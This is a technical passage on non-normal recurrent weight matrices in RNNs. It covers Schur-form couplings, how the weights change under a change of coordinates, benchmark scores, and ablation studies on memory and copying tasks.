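The scores provide evidence that does not depend on reading the matrix. Bits per character is the average of −log₂ p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the character that actually came next, so lower is better. The nnRNN scored 1.47, which corresponds to a typical probability of 36%. Kerg and colleagues ran the comparison with training sequences of two lengths:

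| Network | Units | 150 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RNN | 1,024 | 2.89 | 2.90 |
| RNN with orthogonal start, then unconstrained | 1,024 | 1.62 | 1.66 |
| expRNN | 1,024 | 1.51 | 1.55 |
| expRNN, same number of parameters as nnRNN | 1,386 | 1.49 | 1.52 |
| nnRNN | 1,024 | 1.47 | 1.49 |
| nnRNN, all γ fixed at 0.958 | 1,024 | 1.47 | 1.49 |
| nnRNN, all γ fixed at 1 | 1,024 | 1.46 | 1.49 |

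With equal numbers of units, the nnRNN beat expRNN by 0.04 at 150 steps and 0.06 at 300. Part of this advantage may come from the nnRNN's size, as T alone adds 523,776 parameters, about 40% of its total. Against an expRNN with as many parameters, the lead shrank to 0.02 and 0.03.

An LSTM with 1,024 units reached 1.37, which put it further ahead of the nnRNN than the nnRNN was ahead of expRNN. One of the paper's reviewers found this surprising, given how much more expressive the Schur form was supposed to make the network. Kerg and colleagues answered that gates suit this task particularly well.

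The reviewer who gave the example of growing gradients also objected that the comparison with expRNN was unfair. Only the nnRNN could adjust its moduli, so its lead might have come from them rather than from T. The runs with γ fixed at 1 address this objection, because T is then the only matrix that the nnRNN has and expRNN lacks. At 150 steps, these runs scored 1.46 against 1.49 for the expRNN of equal size, a difference of about three standard errors, so learning T does seem to help.

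The evidence at 300 steps is weaker, because the difference is again 0.03 but the standard error of the nnRNN's score is 0.022. The averages also exclude runs that failed to converge, one of five at 150 steps and two of five at 300. With γ fixed at 0.958, no run failed and the scores matched those of the ordinary nnRNN. This fits the idea that lower moduli let the network use couplings. It also suggests that the network gains little from giving each block its own modulus. Kerg and colleagues did not report the opposite test, with trainable moduli and T fixed at zero, which would show how much of the improvement a little decay could produce alone.

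The network with an orthogonal start and no later constraints can represent every recurrent matrix that the nnRNN can, including those with a large T, yet it scored only 1.62. Greater expressiveness therefore cannot fully explain the scores. The nnRNN's advantage over this network must come from how its parameterization affects training, for example by keeping the moduli near 1 while the couplings grow.

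After publication, Kerg and colleagues reported in the code release that switching to the Adam optimiser and capping the size of gradients improved the nnRNN from 1.47 to 1.40 at 150 steps. This gain of 0.07 is larger than the nnRNN's original lead over expRNN. A search over higher learning rates also improved expRNN, to 1.45 with equal units and 1.43 with equal parameters, so the nnRNN remained ahead by 0.05 and 0.03. The nnRNN's new score is also within 0.03 of the LSTM's published score.

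These better networks were trained with different penalties from the networks Kerg and colleagues had analysed. At 150 steps, the weight of the penalty on γ was 10^(−4) instead of 1, and the weight of the penalty on T was 10^(−5) instead of 10^(−4). Both changes give the moduli and couplings more freedom. The release contains only scores and settings, so the narrow angles and structured T have been reported only for the networks that scored 1.47. Repeating the reading on the later networks would show whether the same structure accompanies better predictions or depended on the original training settings.

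The scores also don't show which couplings matter, because they compare networks that had a trainable T throughout training with networks that never had one. A network could benefit from couplings while it learns and hardly use them afterwards, or it could depend on only a few of them. Kerg and colleagues did not remove couplings from a trained network to find out. Dräger removed couplings from trained copying networks and found that some were necessary even in a network that had started from an orthogonal matrix.

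## Whether the same task produces the same matrix

Kerg and colleagues infer differences between tasks from trained matrices, which assumes that networks trained on the same task end up with similar matrices. This assumption partly fails because, in a linear network, T can take very different values without changing the output. Eigenvalues are more reliable, but only a demanding task determines them. Most tasks have several solutions, and which one a network reaches depends on the starting weights, the training settings and the penalties in the loss.

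### One function, many matrices

In this section, C is the readout matrix. A linear network that starts from the zero state produces the output

```
C h(t) = C U x(t) + C W U x(t−1) + C W² U x(t−2) + …
```

The output depends on the weights only through the products C W^k U. Now take any invertible matrix S and build another network, whose state is S h instead of h:

```
W′ = S W S^(−1)      U′ = S U      C′ = C S^(−1)
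```

In the product C′ (W′)^k U′, every S cancels with an S^(−1), which leaves C W^k U. The two networks therefore give the same output for every input sequence.

The eigenvalues are also the same. If W v = λ v, then W′ (S v) = S W v = λ (S v), so only the eigenvector has changed. The triangular part has no such protection. Take the matrix with eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.8 and a coupling of 1, and let S multiply the second unit's activity by s:

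```
[ 0.9   1/s ]
[  0    0.8 ]
```

The coupling is 0.01 when s = 100 and 100 when s = 0.01. In the original network, a pulse of size 1 in the second unit grew to 2.7. With s = 0.01, the same pulse starts at 0.01 and still reaches 2.7, a 270-fold growth. With s = 100, it starts at 100 and never grows. An observer who sees only inputs and outputs could not tell these networks apart.

| Same for every S | Can change with S |
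|---|---|
| Eigenvalues, and therefore tr(W^k) | T and Henrici's index |
| Rank of W | Singular values and the peak of ‖W^k‖ |
| Number and sizes of the Jordan blocks | Angles between eigenvectors |

If S is orthogonal, nothing in the right-hand column changes in size.

Non-normality therefore describes a network's state as well as its input-output function. It matters when the size of the activity matters, as it does for a unit that saturates, and when there is noise. If every unit receives noise of variance 1, noise in the second unit affects the first a hundred times more strongly with a coupling of 100 than with a coupling of 1. Networks with the same function can therefore have different Fisher memory.

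Training also depends on the coordinates. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to W. A gradient step of size η on W′, translated back into the original coordinates, changes W by

```
−η (S^T S)^(−1) G (S^T S)
```

An ordinary step would change W by −ηG. The two changes agree for every G only if S is a scalar multiple of an orthogonal matrix. Two networks that compute the same function at the start of training can therefore compute different functions after a single update.

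### Limits to the freedom

No choice of S turns a delay line into a normal matrix because, as noted earlier, no change of coordinates makes it diagonal. S can weaken the links, but reducing every link in a 100-unit delay line from 1 to 0.1 shrinks each unit's activity tenfold relative to the unit before it, so the readout must multiply the last unit's activity by 10^99 to compensate. Even then, the normalised index d/‖W‖_F stays at 1.

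The chain with a return link of 10^(−10) is not defective, so a suitable S can make it normal. If S shrinks each unit's activity by a factor of 0.794 relative to the unit before, every link, including the return link, becomes 0.794, and the chain becomes a ring with uniform decay. In exact arithmetic, the ring reproduces the chain's output, provided that the readout multiplies the last unit by eight billion. But a pulse of size 1 shrinks to about 10^(−10) by the time it reaches the last unit, so noise of size 10^(−6) would be thousands of times larger than the signal. In the original chain, the pulse arrives at full size and the same noise has little effect.

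The nonlinearity φ removes most of the freedom. In a tanh network, S can only renumber units and reverse their signs. Both operations are orthogonal, so d is well defined. At low activity, where tanh is nearly linear, other choices of S still give approximately the same output. A ReLU network has more freedom, because multiplying a unit's total input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. S can therefore rescale each unit by a different positive factor if the offsets change to match, so the ReLU version of the chain above can also become a decaying ring.

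Conversely, two linear networks of the same size with the same C W^k U for every k are related by some S, provided that the input can reach every mode and the readout can detect every mode. A mode that receives no input can have any eigenvalue without affecting the output. The task must also constrain the output at enough delays to determine the input-output function.

### Which properties can be recovered from data

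In *Intrinsic Structure*, Dhor and Chen (2026) prove a related result for matrices that have to be estimated. They treat the layers of a transformer as time steps, describe the state at each layer by a list of features, and fit a matrix that maps the features at one layer to those at the next. If the features form a closed set, meaning that the next layer's features depend only on the current ones and the input from other words, this matrix is unique up to a change of coordinates, so its eigenvalues and Jordan block sizes are the same in any coordinates.

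The error in the estimated eigenvalues falls in proportion to 1/√M, where M is the number of samples. Dhor and Chen prove that no method can improve on this rate. In one of the three language models they tested, the measured exponent was −0.506, close to the predicted −0.5.

They also prove that non-normality separates two sets of directions that an analyst might hope to equate. If the eigenvalues are distinct and the eigenvectors are not perpendicular, the principal components of the activity cannot all be eigenvectors. Their example is

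```
[ 0.9    c  ]
[  0    0.5 ]
```

When c gives the eigenvector matrix a condition number of 500, the direction with the least variance is 89.7 degrees from the nearest eigenvector. The fitted matrices had condition numbers between 38 and 495. These depend on the chosen features as much as on the models, since they change with S.

The recoverable directions were also less informative than some others. In a test where a language model had to pick the right name, removing eight principal components reduced its preference for the correct one by 60%, compared with 25% for removing eight eigenvector directions.

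Dhor and Chen proposed calling two models different if their eigenvalues differed by more than the estimation error. By this criterion, two copies of one architecture counted as different models even when they differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. Dhor and Chen attribute this to a mismatch between the two feature lists, which more data does not reduce. For a recurrent network, one can read W directly, so there is no sampling error to compare with. The appropriate comparison is with the spread among networks trained on the same task with different seeds.

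### Starting weights

On the 500-step copy task described earlier, about 10% of the runs that Orhan and Pitkow started from a delay line succeeded, as did 11 of the 462 runs they started from a delay line with weak backward links. None of the runs they started from normal matrices succeeded. They tried each type of starting matrix with every combination of eleven learning rates, six seeds and seven or nine weight settings, so the 10% is the share of these combinations that succeeded, not the chance that a well-tuned network learns the task. The settings for normal matrices included a scale of 0.01, at which the state almost vanishes in one step.

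These failures do not mean that copying requires a chain. Orhan and Pitkow note that an earlier 128-unit network comfortably learned the same 500-step task with a unitary matrix, which is the complex counterpart of an orthogonal one and is normal by construction. So at least two very different starting points lead to a solution, and the orthogonal runs failed because of how training went with those settings, as well as their nonlinearity.

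The choice of initialization hardly affected performance on text. Orhan and Pitkow trained ordinary recurrent networks with four types of initialization to predict characters in the Penn Treebank, and the networks ended between 1.307 and 1.312 bits per character. An LSTM reached 1.175.

All the networks that learned successfully from an orthogonal or identity start had become non-normal. The table gives Henrici's index d, which was zero before training, with its standard error:

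| Task | Units | Identity start | Orthogonal start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two marked numbers, 750 steps | 100 | 2.33 ± 1.02 | 2.74 ± 0.07 |
| Classifying scrambled images | 25 | 1.01 ± 0.12 | 2.72 ± 0.08 |

The results don't include the copying task because no run from these starts succeeded on it. They therefore don't conflict with the small T that Kerg and colleagues found after training on copying.

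Orhan and Pitkow did not divide d by the size of the weights. If training left the Frobenius norm near √N, its value for an unscaled orthogonal matrix, the orthogonally initialised networks would have normalised indices of roughly 0.27 for addition and 0.54 for images, a twofold difference despite nearly equal values of d. The addition networks also used ReLU units, so rescaling their units can change d without changing the outputs.

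On the image task, d depended strongly on the initial recurrent matrix. Networks initialized with an identity matrix ended with just over a third of the non-normality of those initialized with an orthogonal matrix. The averages pool runs with different scales and learning rates, which may account for part of the gap.

To identify the structure that had appeared, Orhan and Pitkow ordered the units by when their activity peaked and then averaged the weights, as described earlier. After training, connections from earlier to later units were stronger on average than those in the opposite direction, and the average weight peaked for connections to units slightly later in the order. Before training, identity matrices had no such peak and orthogonal matrices had a much weaker one.

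Sorting units by when they respond tends to place strongly connected units in sequence, even in a random matrix. This can explain the weak peak before training, so the evidence for a learned chain is the peak's increase during training. The published curves are averages over many networks, so they do not establish that every network contained such a chain.

In LSTMs trained on text, the same analysis found a chain-like peak in the matrix for the proposed new content but not in the matrices for the input, forget and output gates, whose average weights rose steadily with distance in the ordering. Initializing all four matrices as chains gave no advantage over orthogonal initialization. Using a chain for the new content and a rising profile for the gates lowered the loss on characters from 1.230 to 1.227 bits. It also helped slightly on a larger text collection, but not on predicting whole words.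 These patterns are in separate weight matrices, and the LSTM's full Jacobian could have a different structure.

### Four logic tasks

Jarne trained more than 20 tanh networks for each combination of four tasks and two distributions of starting weights, Gaussian and random orthogonal. The tasks were AND, OR and XOR on input pulses, and a flip-flop, in which one input switches the output on and another switches it off.

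Networks that learned the same task had different spectra and different activity. For AND and XOR, the output sometimes has to stay at zero after a pulse. Some networks settled into constant activity and others oscillated indefinitely, with the activity cancelling in the readout in both cases. In a few, the activity died out. In about 10% of networks, all the eigenvalues outside the unit circle were real, so these eigenvalues predicted no gradual rotation.

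The distribution of the initial weights influenced the solution. OR needs only one sustained state besides rest, and networks initialized with Gaussian weights usually ended with one real eigenvalue outside the unit circle. Networks initialized with orthogonal matrices mostly ended with three outside, a real one and a complex pair, although they never used the extra pair for the task. Jarne attributes this to the eigenvalues of an orthogonal matrix all starting on the circle, where a small update can push several of them out.

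Jarne also calculated the normalised Henrici index, which did not differ significantly between the four tasks for a given start. Networks with orthogonal starts stayed nearly normal, while a Gaussian matrix has an index of about 0.71 before any training. (The text and the caption disagree about which histogram belongs to which start, but the description of the orthogonal networks as nearly normal identifies theirs.) The index stayed close to its initial value, as expected given that training changed the standard deviation of the weights by less than 0.5%. An analyst who compared an AND network from one start with an XOR network from the other could easily mistake the effect of the start for an effect of the task.

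In every network, each sustained output state needed at least one real eigenvalue or complex pair outside the unit circle. Beyond this minimum, the task did not determine the number or position of the eigenvalues.

Some of the differences between networks that performed the task equally well appeared only when Jarne gave them inputs that were not used in training. For example, after an AND network had switched its output on, the effect of a further pulse on one input varied from network to network.

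### One recall task, several solutions

Random starts are not the only reason for such differences. Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Efficiency and Robustness Partition the Solution Space for Memory in Recurrent Networks*, show that the best matrix for a task depends on what else the network has to economise on. Their task is as simple as a memory task can be. A linear network in continuous time, with a leak of 1, receives a pulse of size z and has to output z after a delay τ. With u for the input vector and c for a readout vector of length 1, the requirement is

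```
c^T e^((W−I)τ) u = 1
```

This is one equation for all the entries of W and u. The output may do anything before and after τ.

If the only penalty is on the size of the weights, the best solution for τ of at least 1 is W = α·c c^T, with α as close to 1 as stability allows. This rank-one matrix is symmetric and therefore normal, and it holds the value in a single persistent mode.

Gradient descent from very small weights finds a similar matrix, although it does not necessarily stop at α = 1. For τ = 10, Qian and Pehlevan's equations give an eigenvalue of about 1.15. The output starts at 23% of the correct value, reaches 100% at the moment of the test, and would keep growing afterwards. Qian and Pehlevan had to clamp the eigenvalue at 1 to obtain the stable solution.

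Now suppose that the cost is the total activity, the squared length of the state added up over all time. Call it E_x for z = 1. Normal networks do badly here, and perpendicular eigenvectors make it possible to calculate how badly. Let a_i be the decay rate along eigenvector i, and c_i and u_i the sizes of the readout and input along it. Then

```
1 ≤ ( sum of c_i u_i e^(−a_i τ) )²
  ≤ ( sum of u_i² / 2a_i ) · ( sum of c_i² · 2a_i e^(−2 a_i τ) )
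  ≤ E_x / (eτ)
```

The last step holds because 2a·e^(−2aτ) is largest at a = 1/(2τ). So a normal network with any number of units has an activity cost of at least eτ, which is about 27 for τ = 10.

A non-normal network can have a far lower cost. Qian and Pehlevan prove a lower limit of τ/N for any network and show that a chain can come within a factor of about three of this limit. Every mode in the chain decays at the rate N/τ and strongly amplifies what it passes on. The signal stays tiny during the delay and reaches full size only at the readout. For 100 units and τ = 10, the cost approaches 0.31. All the eigenvalues of W are then −9, and from these alone one would expect the network to forget almost immediately.

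Besides the chain, Qian and Pehlevan build an efficient solution from oscillations, using the change-of-basis argument. They begin with a normal network of one decaying mode and many rotation blocks, whose frequencies are multiples of one base frequency. The input sets the phases so that the oscillations largely cancel in the readout until time τ, when their crests align. The cost of this network is still at least eτ. They then apply an S that stretches the state by a factor κ along the readout direction, and reduce the input by the same factor. This leaves the output unchanged but removes most of the activity during the delay.

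For 101 units, τ = 10 and κ = 10, their formulas give the following values. Noise sensitivity is the long-run variance of the output when every unit receives independent noise of strength 1.

| Network | ‖W‖_F² | d/‖W‖_F | Activity cost | Noise sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One decaying mode | 0.9 | 0 | 27 | 10 |
| Oscillations | 8,600 | 0 | 27 | 10 |
| The same oscillations, stretched | 17,000 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 990 |

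The last two networks give the same output to every input, and their recurrent weight matrices have the same eigenvalues. However, one matrix is normal, while the other has about the same index as a random Gaussian matrix.

### The price in noise

The rise in noise sensitivity is unavoidable. Let q(s) be the vector that gives the effect on the output of a small disturbance to each unit, s time units before the readout. At time t, the state x(t) has τ − t left to go, and

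```
q(τ−t)^T x(t) = c^T e^((W−I)(τ−t)) e^((W−I)t) u = 1
```

The product is 1 at every moment of the delay. If the state has shrunk to a length of 0.1, q must have a length of at least 10, so a disturbance in the worst direction has ten times its own size at the output. With E_q for the noise sensitivity, adding up over the delay gives

```
E_x · E_q ≥ τ²
```

For the amplifying chain, E_q grows exponentially with length, reaching around 10^57 for 100 units with links twice as strong as the decay rate.

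Chains had an advantage in Fisher memory because the input had a fixed size, and amplifying it early protected it from later noise. But here the network can shrink its input, and minimising activity pushes it to do so, which leaves a weak signal exposed to noise for most of the delay.

Qian and Pehlevan also searched numerically for the best matrices under mixed costs, using 30 or 50 units. As the weight cost became less important, the solutions changed gradually from a single mode to long amplifying chains with some feedback between the links. For an idealised chain, they estimate that the best length grows as λ^(−1/4), where λ is the relative importance of the weight cost, so a chain ten times as long requires λ to fall by a factor of 10,000. The activity remained low-dimensional throughout because the amplified activity near the readout accounted for most of the variance, so its dimension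 did not indicate how many modes W had. When they added a cost for noise sensitivity, activity no longer vanished during the delay, and its dimension grew with the rank of W.

Similar differences appeared in tanh networks of 80 units, which had to report one of two stimuli throughout a short window after the delay. With a high weight cost, the networks learned low-rank matrices and stored the two stimuli as two stable fixed points. Below a critical weight cost, the fixed points disappeared, and the networks used high-rank matrices and a timed sequence of activity that peaked in the response window. These solutions were more sensitive to noise. Sensitivity was roughly inversely proportional to activity, although the exact bound holds only for linear networks.

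In the experiments, the network remembers a single value. In a task with a list, the items can interfere with each other, which Qian and Pehlevan expect could change the trade-offs substantially. Their results still rule out the common inference that a task needs a persistent mode if a trained network has one, because ordinary training already favours small weights.

### Learning rate and the end of the trial

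Even details that seem irrelevant to the task can change which mechanism a network learns. Kurtkaya, Dinc and colleagues (2025) trained more than 35,000 networks on delayed-response tasks in *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs*. In the simplest version, a network with a rank-two recurrent matrix must keep its output at zero for a set time and then switch it on.

In some networks, the state slowed as it passed a line of slow points. In others, it followed a limit cycle, a closed orbit that attracts nearby states. Both types produced the same kind of sequence across the units during the trial. After the trial, the slow-point networks settled into constant activity, while the limit-cycle networks repeated the sequence.

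For a given delay, networks trained with higher learning rates tended to develop limit cycles, while those trained with lower rates tended to develop slow points. In a simplified model of the slow-point solution, the highest usable learning rate falls with the fourth to fifth power of the delay, so doubling the delay lowers it by a factor of 16 to 32. Requiring the output to return to zero for 30 milliseconds after the response also made limit cycles much more common. One network moved from slow points to a limit cycle during training, so two checkpoints from the same run could lead to different readings of the weights.

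### A task that fixes the eigenvalues

The networks trained by Karuvally and colleagues are an exception to this variety. The researchers trained tanh networks on four tasks in which a network reads a list and must then continue it indefinitely by a linear rule, such as repeating it. They used two network sizes and three strengths of weight penalty, with 20 seeds for each of the 24 settings. In 13 settings, the networks reached a test accuracy of at least 94%. In 12 of these, the average error in the predicted eigenvalue angles was between 0.0005 and 0.011 radians, or at most 0.6 degrees.

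The exception was the smaller network on one task, where it compressed its list as described earlier. Its accuracy was 97%, but its rank did not match the prediction, so Karuvally and colleagues could not calculate an angle error. With the strongest weight penalty, all the networks performed at chance.

The recall task specifies less of the function than the repetition task does. Qian and Pehlevan require the correct output at only one moment, whereas a network that must repeat a list of s items forever has to return each item every s steps. In a linear network, every mode that carries the list must therefore satisfy λ^s = 1. No choice of starting weights or penalties can produce other eigenvalues that do the same job, unless the network uses φ to compress the list.

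Even this agreement extends only to the eigenvalues. In the theory of Karuvally and colleagues, the directions that store the items must be linearly independent but can otherwise be at any angle to each other. The repeating network is a normal ring if these directions are perpendicular and the stored numbers keep their scale as they move from one item's place to the next. If the directions are not perpendicular, the network can have the same eigenvalues and a large T.

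## Testing a reading on the running network

A trained network may have a large T but not use it, because the inputs may never reach the mode where a coupling starts, or the readout may not depend on the mode where it ends. A pattern in W is therefore only a hypothesis about how the network works. One can test it by tracking activity in the Schur modes while the network runs, then removing couplings and rerunning the task.

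### When a coupling matters

In a linear network, one can calculate what a coupling contributes. Let u be the weights of one input and c the weights of one output, so that a pulse of size 1 produces the output c^T W^k u after k steps. Two quantities describe the two ends of a coupling:

```
g(s) = Q^T W^s u          activity in each mode, s steps after the pulse
p(s) = Q^T (W^T)^s c      effect of each mode on the output s steps later
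```

The coupling t_ij leads from mode j to mode i, where i and j belong to different blocks. Its contribution to the output after k steps is

```
t_ij · ( p_i(k−1) g_j(0) + p_i(k−2) g_j(1) + … + p_i(0) g_j(k−1) )
```

Each term corresponds to one step at which activity can cross from j to i. Activity that has crossed never returns to mode j, so removing the coupling leaves g_j and p_i unchanged and subtracts exactly this amount.

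The size of t_ij is only one of three factors. Take the Schur form

```
[ 0.9   1    0  ]
[  0   0.8   5  ]
[  0    0   0.5 ]
```

and suppose that the input enters the second mode and the readout reads the first. The third mode stays empty, so the coupling of 5 carries nothing. The coupling of 1 produces the whole output, 10·(0.9^t − 0.8^t). If the readout read the second mode instead, the output would be 0.8^t. Activity in the first mode would still grow to 2.7, but neither coupling would affect the output.

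### Projecting inputs and readout

The simplest check is to compute Q^T U and Q^T c and sum the squares within each block. On average, each mode receives 1/N of the squared length of a random unit vector, so in a 72-unit network eight modes would receive 11% of a random input. If the hypothesis is a delay line, the modes at its start should receive clearly more than this random share. A mode with no direct weight in the readout may still affect the output later, through other modes, so the check on the readout should include p(s) for every delay the task requires.

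This check is needed because a network's strongest activity may not reveal its output. In *Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks*, Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues (2023) trained networks to produce a signal that rotates clockwise or anticlockwise, depending on a cue. They then reconstructed the output from the principal components, the perpendicular directions along which activity varies most. In a network with small readout weights, two components reconstructed the output almost perfectly (R² = 0.99). In a network with large readout weights, two components recovered almost nothing (R² = 0.005), and a good fit took eight, although five held 90% of the variance. The two largest components of that network rotated in the same direction for both cues, while the output rotated in opposite directions, so inferring the output's rotation from those components would give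 the wrong direction for one cue.

Qian and Pehlevan computed the equivalent of p for each mode of their recall networks. When training strongly penalised activity, they similarly found that the modes with the most variance were not those with the most influence on the output. They also trained networks to reproduce a choice signal recorded from the motor cortex of mice, then pushed the state along directions outside the main task-related ones. These pushes reversed the network's choice more often when training had favoured low activity more strongly.

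### Following a pulse

The next step is to run the network twice on the same sequence, adding a small pulse to one input in one of the runs. The difference between the two states, multiplied by Q^T, shows which modes hold the pulse at each step. Using a real sequence instead of silence keeps the units at their normal activity, and therefore at their normal slopes.

One test is to plot the sum of the squares of each block's modes over time. In a network of pure rotations, every block keeps its share of the pulse, apart from decay. This is true even of a ring, whose waves only change phase. In a delay line, the pulse moves from later blocks to earlier ones and then disappears. This plot can distinguish two cases that look alike in Orhan and Pitkow's ordering of units by peak time.

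A pulse is most informative when the analyst also changes the network at a chosen moment. Hawes and Nolan (2026), in *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, trained an agent to stop at a reward zone on a track. On some trials no cue marked the zone, so the agent had to work out its position from its speed. For modes they used the left singular vectors of W rather than Schur modes. These vectors are perpendicular directions ranked by how strongly W can drive them. A one-step change in speed pushed the two leading modes away from their values for the agent's true position, and the network corrected the error one step later. The correction failed when Hawes and Nolan reduced W to its two leading modes just before the correction, which shows that the weaker modes supplied it.

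### Comparing with the linear prediction

According to the Schur form, the pulse should follow the powers of B + T. One can test how far this holds by doubling the pulse and checking whether the response doubles. In the linear model, the tanh unit with a self-connection of 1 would keep its value indefinitely. With the tanh, it still has 97% of its starting value after ten steps if it starts at 0.1, but only 36% if it starts at 1.

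A nonlinearity can also carry activity against the direction of the couplings. Suppose two units have Schur modes (0.87, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0.87). A total input of size 2 entirely along the first mode gives the units 1.73 and 1. The tanh turns these into 0.94 and 0.76, which puts 0.19 into the second mode. A linear network could not do this, because the Schur form has no coupling from the first mode to the second. With an input of size 0.2, only 0.0006 ends up in the second mode.

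The linear model may also fit one phase of a task better than another. Karuvally and colleagues note that when each new output combines several stored items, the recurrent weights start combining the items before all of them have arrived. The input weights then have to both load each item and suppress the recurrence, which no linear input can do. Karuvally and colleagues therefore apply their linear model only after the list has ended, and an analyst should measure the error separately for loading and replay.

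Where the linear description holds, it can show what a network has stored. Karuvally, Sejnowski and Siegelmann (2024), in *Hidden Traveling Waves bind Working Memory Variables in Recurrent Neural Networks*, propagated the readout weights through powers of the recurrent matrix to find the directions in which a trained network stores each item. The activity of single units showed no pattern related to the list, but in coordinates along these directions, each item moved from slot to slot and re-entered at the start, as in a ring. This method first discards every direction whose eigenvalue has modulus below 1, so it would miss a delay line. It also needs a pseudo-inverse, and the earlier paper reports that small errors there can hide the pattern even when the eigenvalues match the theory. Schur modes don't need a pseudo-inverse because the inverse of Q is Q^T.

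### Removing couplings from a copying network

A successful pulse test shows that activity passes through a coupling, but not that the coupling is necessary for the task. Dräger tested for necessity by removing couplings from trained tanh networks. In the main experiment, a network receives eight symbols, each made of eight numbers that are +1 or −1, and then outputs the list repeatedly without further input. Accuracy is the share of numbers with the correct sign over the first 128 outputs, which is 16 rounds of the list. Guessing gives 0.5.

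Dräger orders the Schur blocks by decreasing eigenvalue modulus and splits them at 0.9 times the largest modulus. Blocks above this cutoff form the leading group, which the paper calls R, and the rest form the weaker group, C. In the 72-unit network that started from an orthogonal matrix, 64 modes are in the leading group and eight in the weaker one. The split divides T into three parts:

| Couplings | Dräger's name | Possible entries |
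|---|---|---|
| Inside the leading group | T_RR | up to 2,016 |
| Inside the weaker group | T_CC | up to 28 |
| From weaker to leading modes | T_C→R | 512 |

Dräger set one or more of these parts to zero, rebuilt W with the same Q and B, and reran the task without changing the input or readout weights:

| Couplings removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 1.00 |
| Inside the weaker group | 1.00 |
| Inside the leading group | 0.876 |
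| Inside both groups | 0.875 |
| From weaker to leading | 0.639 |
| From weaker to leading, and inside the weaker group | 0.639 |
| From weaker to leading, and inside the leading group | 0.624 |
| All | 0.624 |

A copying network can therefore depend on non-normal couplings even if it starts from an orthogonal matrix, although Kerg and colleagues' copying network ended with T close to zero. The drops in accuracy are also larger than they may look. If errors were independent, an accuracy of 0.876 would mean that 35% of the symbols were error-free, and 0.639 would mean 3%.

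Because B stays the same, the network in the last row has the same eigenvalues as the intact one, yet it performs barely better than guessing, while the intact network copies perfectly.

The effect of restoring one part also depends on which others are present. Restoring the couplings inside the leading group raises accuracy by 0.015 if the weaker modes are cut off, and by 0.125 if they are connected. The couplings inside the weaker group make no difference in any combination, but they account for at most 28 of the 2,556 possible entries, and Dräger does not report their size. Once the couplings from weaker to leading modes are removed, the weaker group can hardly affect the output unless the readout uses it directly or the tanh carries its activity to the leading modes, so only two of the four comparisons really test the couplings inside the weaker group.

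The loss from cutting the weaker modes off is the most robust of these results. With P for the projection onto the leading modes, the matrix without these couplings is

```
P W P + (I − P) W (I − P)
```

which depends on which modes lead but not on their order within the group. The 0.876 could change under a different ordering of the leading modes, and couplings hidden inside 2×2 blocks remain in place throughout. Dräger also tried cutoffs of 0.85 and 0.95 and got the same accuracies. (They are 0.634 instead of 0.639 for cutting the weaker modes off, a difference too small to matter.) But all three cutoffs put the same number of modes in each group, so this was effectively the same experiment three times. It does show a clear gap between the moduli of the two groups.

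The leading group has exactly 64 modes, and a ring that stores eight symbols of eight numbers each needs 8 × 8 = 64 dimensions. This match suggests that the modes form such a ring, which their eigenvalue angles could confirm.

### A normal network as a control

Dräger also trained a network whose recurrent matrix stays normal at every step of training:

```
W = O D O^T,      O = (I − A)(I + A)^(−1),      A^T = −A
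```

The Cayley transform used to compute O always gives an orthogonal matrix, and D contains only real eigenvalues and pure rotation blocks, so T is zero by construction, apart from rounding. This network also copied with an accuracy of 1.00, and none of the removals changed that.

The unchanged accuracy shows that decomposing and rebuilding W does no damage by itself. It is not evidence about whether couplings are dispensable, because there were none to remove. The network's success proves that the task can be solved without T, so the couplings that the other network needed are specific to its solution. The Cayley network has 68 leading modes, four more than a ring requires, so the count is not always exact.

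### When the couplings act

The accuracies are averages over 128 steps, so a network that scores 0.64 might replay the list perfectly for 36 steps and then perform at chance, or it might make errors at the same rate throughout. Plotting accuracy against time would show whether the network loses the list or never stored it properly.

Switching matrices partway through a trial would be even more informative. In a linear network, leading modes never feed weaker ones, so the weaker modes decay at their own rate once the input ends. Their couplings to the leading group could therefore matter only while the list is being loaded and shortly afterwards. In a tanh network, the nonlinearity can keep driving the weaker modes. If the analyst removes the couplings after the last symbol and accuracy falls, the network needs them for replay. Otherwise, it needs them for loading.

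### Three other tasks

Dräger repeated the removals on three tasks, each with three 64-unit networks that started from orthogonal matrices. In the flip-flop task, the network remembers three bits. In the sine task, it produces a wave at a frequency set by a cue. In the integration task, it adds up one of several inputs, depending on the context. The error measure is the mean squared error divided by the variance of the correct output, so 0 is perfect and 1 is as bad as always giving the average. The table shows the increase in error with its standard error:

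| Task | Error when intact | Without weaker-to-leading couplings | Without couplings inside the weaker group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip-flop | 0.0048 | +0.095 ± 0.009 | +0.050 ± 0.005 |
| Sine | 0.0036 | +1.73 ± 0.34 | +2.08 ± 0.23 |
| Integration | 0.0104 | +0.37 ± 0.16 | +0.94 ± 0.03 |

Removing the couplings inside the leading group had almost no effect on the flip-flop and sine tasks. Removing those inside the weaker group did not harm the copying network, but they were essential for the sine and integration tasks. So no part of T is safe to ignore in general.

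The flip-flop networks' error grew about 20-fold, but they still accounted for 90% of the variance. The integration networks without couplings inside the weaker group did little better than a constant output. In the sine task, the error of about 2 was larger than a constant output would give. A wave with the right amplitude but the wrong frequency would produce an error of that size, so these networks may have kept oscillating incorrectly instead of falling silent.

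"Weaker" is relative to the largest modulus in each network. If that modulus is 1.3, a mode with modulus 1.1 belongs to the weaker group even though it grows at low activity. Dräger does not report how many modes each group has in these tasks. If only a few modes are in the leading group, nearly all of T lies inside the weaker group, and removing it is a far larger intervention than in the copying network.

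### Effect per amount removed

To allow for differences in size, Dräger also reports a normalised sensitivity, the increase in error divided by the removed share of the matrix:

```
increase in error
─────────────────────────────
‖removed couplings‖_F / ‖W‖_F
```

The paper uses its T, which is B + T here, in place of W, but the norm is the same. In the sine task, the sensitivity was 21.1 ± 5.1 for the couplings from weaker to leading modes and 12.3 ± 1.5 for those inside the weaker group, although removing the second set caused the larger raw error. Dividing the raw errors by these sensitivities suggests that the removed parts made up roughly 8% and 17% of the norm of W, respectively, so fairly small couplings had large effects.

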